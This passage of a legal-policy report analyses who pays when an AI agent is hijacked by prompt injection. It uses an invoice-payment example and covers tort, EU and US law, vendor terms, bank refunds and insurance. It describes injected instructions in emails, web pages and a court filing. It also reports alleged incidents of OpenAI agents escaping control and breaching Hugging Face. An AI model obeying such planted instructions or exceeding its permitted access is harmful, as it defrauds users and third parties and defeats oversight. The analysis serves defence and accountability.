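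People harmed by a hijacked agent cannot sue the agent itself. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, points out that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court, and expects judges to look for the person or company behind it. Some scholars would give AI systems a limited legal personality. Herbosch (2025) objects in *Liability for AI Agents* that somebody would then have to define the agent's legal capacity, give it money and appoint people to represent it.

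The attacker is liable to both victims, but he is usually anonymous, abroad or penniless. Prosecuting him for hacking may also be difficult. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, observes that the author of an indirect injection never accesses the system directly. The agent accesses it for him, with valid permission. Laws against fraud would still cover the theft.

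The realistic defendants are therefore the invoice company, the agent vendor and the model developer. The clerk could be liable in theory, but an employer is normally liable for its employees' mistakes at work and has more money.

### Treating the agent's acts as the company's own

The company still owes the supplier the €38,200, because paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt, and the supplier can claim that money without proving fault. The supplier's borrowing costs and the customer's losses are harder to recover, because the victims need a legal reason to hold the company responsible for what its software did.

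In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

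*Moffatt* is only a modest precedent for a hijack, because the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and nobody had attacked the chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. After this decision, the invoice company could hardly blame the agent alone, but it could still argue that, unlike Air Canada, it had taken reasonable care.

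American statutes deal more directly with contracts that software makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Both acts date from around 2000, when their drafters had automated ordering systems in mind, and neither covers the case where a program follows a stranger's instruction.

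Suppose the hijacked agent could also place orders and bought €20,000 worth of laptops for delivery to the attacker. The company would argue that the order was like a forged signature. The seller would reply that the company had chosen the agent and given it the power to buy. The seller could also rely on apparent authority, which binds a company when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent may act for it. A seller who had filled the agent's orders for a year would have a good argument, though a sudden order to an unfamiliar address would weaken it.

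Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, sees promise in *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Under it, the invoice company would be liable for a hijacked agent much as it would for a clerk who carelessly paid a fraudster. But an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in a program. Herbosch considers such analogies misplaced because current law treats AI systems as tools.

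### Negligence and the cost of care

Unless a rule makes the company automatically liable, the victims have to prove negligence. According to Herbosch, this requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach.

The duty may be the hardest part for the supplier to establish. American law recognises no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. The supplier's borrowing costs are a loss of this kind. The customer has a better argument, because companies often have a separate duty to protect personal data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a user's claim on this basis after hackers took names, email addresses and other details.

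To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, courts sometimes use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

For the invoice company, the relevant loss is the amount that the precaution would avert. In the earlier example, limiting each hijack to €5,000 cut the expected annual loss from €480,000 to €6,000. Suppose that the agent's restricted account, the payment check and the phone calls to suppliers together cost €60,000 a year. Then

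€60,000 < €480,000 − €6,000 = €474,000,

and the company should have paid for them.

That result assumes 0.5% of poisoned emails succeed. At 0.1%, the controls would still avert €94,800 a year. They would be worth less than €60,000 only if fewer than about one poisoned email in 1,600 succeeded. A company with a very resistant model could therefore argue that it needed no further controls, but it would have trouble proving such a low rate.

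A court should also weigh each precaution by how much loss it prevents beyond the other controls. Once those are in place, hiring someone for €45,000 to review every payment a second time could prevent at most €6,000 in losses, so the company would not be careless to go without the second review. But taking away the agent's power to change bank details takes a few hours of a clerk's time and prevents most of the loss, so leaving out that precaution would be very hard to justify.

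The formula's result depends on whose losses count. Most of the €474,000 in averted losses would have fallen on the company itself, and a court deciding what care the company owed to other people may count only the harm to them. If suppliers and customers would have borne a tenth of the averted loss, their share would be €47,400, which is less than the controls cost. An economist would count the whole loss, since the same controls prevent all of it.

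In practice, judges seldom have figures this exact and rely heavily on what careful companies do. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to rise quickly, so that supervising an agent lightly may seem reasonable today but negligent once better practices are common. A plaintiff can already cite the six cyber agencies' joint guidance on human approval, and the invoice company would have to explain why it hadn't followed that guidance.

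### Does the attacker's crime break the chain of causation?

Defendants will blame the attacker. Courts have long accepted that a later event can be a "superseding cause", which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, and a stranger's deliberate crime is a natural candidate. But an important exception applies when the risk of that crime was the reason the defendant had a duty to take care.

In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay because locking the door was supposed to prevent theft. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, contains the same principle. A third person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the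 defendant's conduct negligent.

This principle fits the invoice agent well. One of the main reasons to restrict the agent's access to bank details is that somebody may hijack it. If the company admits that it should have guarded against hijacks, it can't easily argue that a hijack was an extraordinary event that ended its responsibility.

#### What the industry's warnings prove

The defendants would also have difficulty calling the attack unforeseeable after the public warnings from OpenAI and the NCSC. A court would usually require the company to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the white text or the particular supplier. Herbosch similarly rejects the claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation, since the type of output a current system produces is generally foreseeable. Lawyers in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect breaches by autonomous agents to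 become easier to call foreseeable as they become more frequent.

However, the same warnings help a defendant on the question of breach. If nobody can build a model that always resists injection, a developer isn't careless merely because its model was hijacked, even if it foresaw the attack. The customer would have to identify a precaution the developer could have taken at reasonable cost, such as using a known training method or not recommending a weak model for payments.

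The invoice company's mistake was to let an agent redirect large payments when it knew the agent might be hijacked. The claim against the company is different because it doesn't depend on whether the injection could have been prevented. The claim gets stronger as developers and agencies publicise the weakness more widely. A vendor that sold the agent specifically for paying invoices, without a payment check, is open to much the same criticism.

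A vendor's warnings also affect its customers and third-party victims differently. A vendor that told the invoice company to use the agent only with low-risk data can argue that the company ignored its advice. It cannot make that argument against the supplier, who never saw the warning and may not have known that an agent was involved.

#### Proving that a precaution would have worked

The victims must still show that the missing precaution would have prevented their loss. This is difficult if the company left out only a text filter, because a determined attacker might have reworded the email until it passed. It is much easier if the company left out the payment check, which works however the attacker words the email.

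The evidence may be hard to obtain. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts an ordinary email generator, where the user reads a draft and decides whether to send it, with agents, whose long, branching and partly opaque chains of actions will be hard to trace in tort cases. Cline investigated its own incident in detail, but the link between a malicious issue and the stolen credentials is still an inference. A supplier with a good case could be unable to prove it without access to the invoice company's logs.

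Human approval may complicate the chain further. If a clerk approved the change of bank details, the vendor will say the clerk caused the loss. This defence is weak when the product sends dozens of vague requests a day, since the vendor should expect people to miss a fraudulent one. It is stronger when the request clearly showed a new foreign account and included an instruction to phone the supplier.

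European data protection law is more favourable to the customer. After hackers took the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an organisation isn't excused merely because criminals caused the damage. To be excused, it must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the organisation's security was inadequate, but the organisation must show that its measures were appropriate. The invoice company would therefore have to justify letting an agent that reads strangers' emails send customers' details to outside addresses.

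### What California's AB 316 changes

Besides blaming the attacker, a defendant might blame the agent's own decision. California's AB 316 has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Under the law, anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording is broad enough to cover the invoice company, the agent vendor and the model developer.

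However, AB 316 doesn't make any of them liable. The victims still have to prove every element of their claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The invoice company could still argue that a criminal made the model act, even though it could not use the model's autonomy as a defense. The statute may therefore matter less after a prompt injection than when an agent does harm without an attacker.

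### Product liability in the United States

The invoice company's contract with the vendor will largely decide whether it can recover any of its money from the vendor. The supplier and the customer have no contract with the vendor, but they could sue it for negligence or try a product liability claim. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, in some cases without proof of carelessness.

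Some American courts have treated software as a service rather than a product, and a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers has a good argument that it provides a service. Herbosch nevertheless thinks courts will probably treat AI agents as products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of its app. A California court has since coordinated similar claims against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). These disputes concern what chatbots told people, but a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would also matter for agents.

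The victims would then have to identify a defect. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a plaintiff could point to missing guardrails or a failure to require human approval for high-stakes actions, and expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible. A safer invoice product was feasible, since the vendor could have added a payment check with a few lines of code, as in the earlier example. The model developer has a better defence, because nobody has built a general-purpose model that resists every injection. The victims could compare its model with a more resistant one, but they would also have to show that the more resistant model would have ignored this email.

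Even a clear defect may not help them, because product liability consistently excludes purely economic loss. The supplier would probably recover nothing this way, and the customer little. American product liability law suits an agent that controls a car or a medical device better than one that pays invoices.

A vendor can also become liable by doing a job on its customer's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a company whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, but it suggests that a vendor can't always avoid a claim by calling itself a mere supplier of tools.

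### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to agents sold before then. A software update that substantially changes an older agent could bring it under the new rules. The table sets out the provisions that matter most after a hijack.

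| Article | Rule | Meaning for a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity | A hobbyist who publishes an agent is exempt; a company that builds it into a product is not |
| 4 | Software is a product | An agent qualifies even if it runs on the vendor's servers |
| 5 and 6 | Individuals can claim for death, injury, and damage to certain property and data | Businesses cannot claim, and the list omits purely financial loss |
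| 7 | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | A court must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements |
| 8 | The makers of the product and of a defective component can both be liable | The agent vendor, and possibly the model developer, can be defendants |
| 9 and 10 | Courts can order disclosure and must sometimes presume a defect or a causal link | The victim may not need to explain how the model failed |
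| 11 | A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge | The defence is weak for an attack that everyone knows about |
| 13 | A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability | A vendor with a defective agent cannot pass the loss on to the attacker |

The directive thus largely settles the argument about the attacker for claims within its scope. Its recitals, which explain the articles, give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer must still pay the victim in full, but it may try to recover the money from the attacker.

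The rules on proof should also help victims. A court must presume that the agent was defective if the vendor refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, or if the agent violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the victim shows that it is likely. The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions.

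The state-of-the-art defence in Article 11 covers only defects that nobody could have discovered. Programmers have discussed prompt injection since 2022, so a vendor can hardly rely on this defence, even if nobody can fix the weakness. A more promising defence is that the agent was not defective, because no informed person expects the model to resist every attack. The recitals limit this argument by stating that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Much would depend on whether a court thinks people are still entitled to expect checks on an agent's most dangerous actions.

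The directive would still do little for the two victims of the invoice hijack. The supplier is a business, so it has no claim. The customer is an individual, but a privacy violation or a purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself. She could claim if the theft had caused her a medically recognised psychological injury. The invoice company is also an unlikely defendant, because it used the agent without making or selling it.

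A private person whose home assistant followed instructions on a malicious web page and deleted the family's photographs could claim the recovery cost from the vendor, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The supplier therefore has to rely on contract law and each country's own rules about fault.

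### The lawsuits of 2026

No court appears to have decided who must pay for a loss caused by an agent hijacked through prompt injection. The closest ruling penalised a person who planted an injection, and it does not address the liability of an organisation whose agent obeys one. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes how a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in a court filing, in white 3-point text, for any AI reading it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically.

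The main lawsuits over agents concern OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, which involved no outside attacker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that it violated the state's computer crime law. LASST cites AB 316 to prevent the company from blaming its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

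Hugging Face, the obvious victim, has not sued, so LASST, which seeks an injunction rather than damages, had to show an injury of its own. It cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing others on the incident. If OpenAI persuades the court that this injury is too slight, the case could end without a ruling on responsibility for agents.

The claim also depends on what the company's staff knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of causing the access knowingly or in "willful blindness". That accusation might be plausible against a company that had seen its agents escape before. It would be much harder to prove against an invoice company whose agent broke into another system because of one email. The federal hacking statute also requires intent.

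California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

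Bonta's case relies heavily on foreseeability. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years, then tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it doesn't help OpenAI show the problem was unforeseeable. If the court accepts the state's argument, victims of prompt injection could cite the industry's warnings as evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

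In a different kind of dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an agent that logged in to people's Amazon accounts and shopped for them. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a federal court granted a preliminary injunction in March, finding that Comet probably violated federal and state hacking laws because it had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The case is now on appeal. If the appeals court accepts that reasoning, a vendor could face claims from the owners of websites its agents use, as well as from its customers and their trading partners.

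*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which builds AI models, has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### Who should bear the loss

The proposals for reform differ most over whether a careful company should be liable. Nearly everyone would make the invoice company pay if it had let the agent redirect payments without any check. But a hijack can cause harm even when the company has taken every reasonable precaution, and someone must then bear a loss that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

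| Rule | If the company skipped obvious controls | If the company had reasonable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company pays | The victims bear their own losses |
| Negligence with a safe harbour | The company pays | The victims bear their own losses, after a simpler trial |
| Strict liability for the deployer | The company pays | The company pays |
| Strict liability for the developer | The developer pays, perhaps less the company's share | The developer pays |
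| Liability for whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply | Probably the company | Perhaps the vendor or the developer |

#### Negligence, with or without a safe harbour

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects negligence to remain the main rule. He says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, also defends negligence, with qualifications, as a rule for model developers, though mainly with physical injury in mind.

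One problem with applying negligence to prompt injection is that a company that has taken reasonable care is not liable for the remaining losses. They stay with the victims, who had no say in the decision to use an agent. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Herbosch adds that negligence may not discourage people from doing too much of a risky activity. A company that runs 100 agents carefully imposes more risk on others than a company that runs one, but owes nothing extra for that added risk.

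A safe harbour would make the standard more predictable by protecting any company that adopts a set list of controls. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a similar defence to some data breach claims for businesses whose security programmes follow a recognised framework. For agents, the list might include separate accounts, payment checks and logs that the agent can't alter. A fixed list would help small companies, which can't easily guess what a judge will consider reasonable.

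Companies might install only what the list names, even as attackers change their methods. A list that required "human approval" would protect a company from liability even if its clerk approved 300 requests a week without reading them. As with a legal duty to check payments, it would be better for the list to specify results and require the company to show that it has tested them. Victims would still bear the remaining losses.

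#### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it was careful. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes applying it to whoever deploys the model, much as the law often makes farmers pay for damage by their animals. A deployer could not avoid liability by choosing an open-source model. The supplier and the customer would know whom to sue, and the invoice company would have to consider their losses when deciding whether to use an agent.

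Herbosch would put strict liability on developers instead, especially for complex systems, because they can best improve performance and because a bystander can do nothing to avoid the harm. He prefers deployers to have a flexible duty that rises with their knowledge of the system. A deployer that knew exactly what could go wrong would in practice face something close to strict liability. It should also be unable to make the developer pay for the deployer's carelessness. Since the public warnings about prompt injection are clear, his approach would probably place a heavy duty on the invoice company.

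Lior's position is similar. She told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. She also thinks a claim can succeed even if the model's workings are secret, because a court can sometimes infer fault from what happened. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can conclude that something was wrong without inspecting its software. The inference is less obvious for a hijacked agent, since even a good model sometimes fails.

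The strongest objection to making developers strictly liable is that they can't see how deployers use their models. The same model might summarise recipes for one customer and control bank transfers for another, and the developer would have to charge both for the risk that the second creates. Herbosch himself worries that making developers pay for all the harm may discourage useful products, because AI can benefit people who pay nothing for it. He suggests spreading some of the loss through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. His argument is more persuasive for medical research than for invoice processing, where the company using the agent receives most of the benefit.

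#### Whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

Another approach is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Position*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, likewise starts from the question of who is best able to prevent harm. American courts have used this idea in payment fraud cases. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over one car dealer's email account and got a second dealer, which was buying 20 vehicles from the first, to send him the money. A federal appeals court wanted the trial court to work out which dealer had been in the better position to prevent the fraud.

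In the invoice case, who can act most cheaply depends on the precaution. Removing the agent's power to change bank details is cheapest for the company, and securing the supplier's mailbox is cheapest for the supplier. A payment check is probably cheapest for the vendor to build. If writing and testing one costs €20,000, 1,000 customers doing it separately would spend €20 million, whereas the vendor could build the software once and let each customer connect its own supplier file. Only the developer can make the model more resistant to prompt injection.

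This approach gives everyone a reason to do what they do best, but applying it after each loss would be slow and expensive. The supplier might have to sue three companies to recover a few thousand euros in borrowing costs, and each would blame the others. Letting outside victims claim from the deployer would be simpler. The deployer could then recover the money from the vendor or developer that could have prevented the loss more cheaply. Similarly, under the new EU directive, if several manufacturers are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from one of them and leave them to divide the cost.

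The arrangement works only if the deployer can pay and its contract lets it recover some of the money from the vendor. Prompt injection makes both conditions especially hard to meet because many companies can suffer losses at once. A small vendor could go bankrupt if it faced claims for even part of the €100 million in losses from the bad year in the earlier example. Even a victim with a perfect legal case would then have to wait for payment alongside the vendor's other creditors.

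## Contracts, payment rules and insurance

Most losses from hijacked agents will never reach a court, so the vendor's terms, the bank's refund rules and the company's insurance usually determine who bears them. Under typical terms, the invoice company has little chance of recovering even part of its loss from the vendor.

### Vendors' terms

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what agents do and share on their behalf. Users must set appropriate limits, supervise the agent, monitor their accounts, and take any payment error to the bank or payment provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make the user responsible for "all Actions". They also warn against relying on any action without independently confirming its accuracy, but a user who did that every time would save little work by having an agent.

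Anthropic and OpenAI both provide their services "as is" and limit what they will pay. Anthropic's limit is the greater of $100 and the customer's fees for the previous six months. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, set the limit at the greater of $100 and a year's fees. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $5,000 because an agent was hijacked could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, and would first have to show that the company was liable.

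The terms can also require the customer to indemnify the vendor, which means covering the vendor's losses, such as the cost of being sued. Anthropic requires this of every consumer for claims related to their use of the service, including actions the service takes, while OpenAI requires it only of businesses. If a small firm used ChatGPT under these terms and an unpaid supplier sued OpenAI, the firm might have to cover OpenAI's costs. In its service terms, OpenAI indemnifies business customers only against intellectual property claims, and not at all for beta products.

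Other vendors have similar terms. The Loyal Agents project surveyed consumer terms at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found that all four shift risk to the user without an express disclaimer, and that paying for a subscription changes little. Google's terms for Gemini also include an "as is" clause and a liability cap. Perplexity, which makes the Comet shopping agent, excludes indirect and consequential damages in a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

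OpenAI's terms do not mention prompt injection, and neither do Anthropic's clauses on actions, liability and indemnity. Anthropic comes closest, warning that actions may not "operate as you intended". Both companies discuss the attack at length in their security publications, but a customer who read only the contract would not learn that a stranger's email could redirect the agent.

These terms bind the customer but not the unpaid supplier, who can still sue the vendor. They also apply only as far as the law allows, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but the invoice company probably can't.

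### When a bank must refund the payment

OpenAI directs users with a payment error to their bank, but the bank may not owe them a refund. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. It defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). If the consumer gave someone access to the account, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise.

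*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, applies that exception to AI agents. If a consumer gives an agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even when they go beyond what the consumer intended.

On this reading, whether the consumer gets a refund depends on who sends the money. If planted text makes the agent reveal a bank password and the attacker then logs in and sends the money, the transfer is unauthorised, because guidance from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, covers stolen credentials. If the same text makes the agent send the money itself, the consumer probably bears the loss.

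Consumers can reasonably argue that the exception is for a "person" who received access, and software is not a person. The person behind the transfer was the attacker, and the consumer gave the attacker no access. Lande (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The CBA, an association of American retail banks, concluded after a symposium that it is unclear how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. A bill described by Alston & Bird (2024) would have extended refunds to some transfers induced by fraud. Its exception for people with access covered only a "natural person", so a bank could not have used the exception against a customer whose agent had paid.

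A bank cannot use its contract to make a consumer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. OpenAI's clause on responsibility for transactions should not change this limit, since the bank is not a party to that agreement.

Regulation E covers only consumers, so none of this helps the invoice company. State laws on business transfers usually let a bank treat a payment as the company's own if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. A payment the company's agent made with a valid credential would normally pass such a procedure.

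#### European and British rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that somebody used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer consented. These rules are better for customers than the American rule as Goodwin reads it.

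However, customers must take reasonable care of their credentials, and in most cases those who are grossly negligent bear the whole loss. A bank could argue that giving a password to an agent that reads strangers' emails is grossly negligent. Neither law mentions AI agents, so a court would have to decide whether permission to "pay my bills" counts as consent to a payment that an attacker chose. Banks can also agree on less protective terms with larger businesses.

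Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into authorising a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities. But it was designed for fraud that deceives a person, and an attacker who hijacks an agent may never deceive its user. The bank could then refuse a refund under both sets of rules, arguing that the user authorised the agent's payment and was not tricked into it.

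| How a consumer's money leaves the account | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks a password and the attacker uses it | Refund | Refund, unless the customer was grossly negligent | Refund, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The hijacked agent pays, using access the customer gave it | Probably no refund | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| The customer confirms a false payment that the agent prepared | Usually no refund | Usually no refund | Often a refund, up to £85,000 |

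### Signed mandates

Payment companies are trying to avoid some of these disputes by recording what the user agreed to. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol relies on mandates, digitally signed records of the user's instructions. If anyone alters a mandate, its signature no longer matches.

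According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, the current version has two linked mandates. The checkout mandate records what the user wants to buy and on what conditions, and the payment mandate records the amount, timing and means of payment. Both are "open" while the purchase is undecided and "closed" once it is final.

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy printer toner overnight for no more than €200. Under the AP2 specification, she signs open mandates with that description and limit. When the agent has chosen a seller, closed mandates fix the exact basket and payment. The other parties can then check that the purchase fits what she signed. The specification also provides for receipts and for using the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

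If a hijacked agent tried to spend €2,000, the purchase would not match the mandate, so the payment provider could refuse it. Someone other than the deployer runs this policy check, which resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

But suppose a malicious web page steers the agent to the attacker's shop, which charges €199 for toner that never arrives. Every signature is valid. The mandates prove that the user set a limit and that the agent stayed within it, but not why the agent chose that shop. Even if she had signed the final basket, her signature would not prove that the screen showed it accurately or that she had read it. In a dispute, the bank could even use a valid mandate against her as proof that she had authorised the purchase. A mandate that named a trusted shop would have protected her better, but would have left the agent less to decide.

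Mastercard developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. In May 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, announced that it had taken on both Verifiable Intent and AP2. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that payment systems are still designed for a person who is present at checkout, and that without a common standard, companies will build incompatible systems.

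Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has shopping agents sign their requests so that shops can tell recognised agents from malicious bots. A hijacked agent still has its valid key, so the signature would not reveal the hijack. Visa connected its agent payments to ChatGPT in June 2026. ConductAtlas finds that liability for unwanted purchases made through ChatGPT is not clearly divided between the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer.

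### What ordinary insurance covers

If neither the vendor nor the bank pays, the company may turn to its insurer. Many American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording.

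| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

All three define generative AI broadly. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), which is form CG 40 48, includes any machine-based system trained on data that can "create content or responses", and this covers an agent built on a language model. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. In Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, the analyst Matt Levin warns that a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributes to a claim.

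These exclusions would make little difference to the invoice hijack, because a general liability policy does not normally cover a stolen €38,200 or a supplier's borrowing costs. The exclusions matter more if a hijacked agent controls machinery and injures a worker, or publishes something defamatory.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. As of July, he did not know how many insurers had adopted the forms. State regulators have raised few objections, and Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports an outright disapproval rate of less than 1% for AI exclusions.

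A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley could affect the invoice company more. It applies to policies for directors and for professional errors, and removes cover for claims over the use of AI, including alleged breaches of any legal duty concerning AI. It would probably exclude a negligence claim by the supplier.

#### Cyber and crime policies

A company hit by prompt injection would probably claim first on its cyber policy. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, expect most such claims to stay under cyber policies, but say it is unclear whether an injection counts as "unauthorised access" to a computer system. The agent had permission, so the insurer can argue that the access was authorised, as a defendant can under the American hacking statute. Crime policies often cover money that an employee sends after being deceived, but they may not apply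 when the attacker deceives software.

The insurer Chubb advises brokers to ask whether a client's cyber policy covers prompt injection, and whether lower limits apply to losses from causes such as social engineering. Evidently, brokers can't assume they know the answer. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* finds it just as unclear whether cyber policies cover harm that an agent does by itself, as happened at Hugging Face. Coverage should be clearer for prompt injection, because a human attacker is behind it. Even so, the invoice company could have both a cyber and a crime policy and find that each insurer thinks the other should cover the loss.

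### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. A policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), listed at $50 million, appeared to cover 44 of the threats. One from Armilla, which offers up to $25 million, appeared to cover 30. The researchers relied mainly on public material, including marketing pages, so they regard their totals as an upper bound. A company would have to read the policy itself to know whether it covers a hijack.

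None of the products clearly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta, and none seemed to be priced according to whether an agent has that combination of access. Leung and colleagues conclude that a company should fix such a design before trying to insure it.

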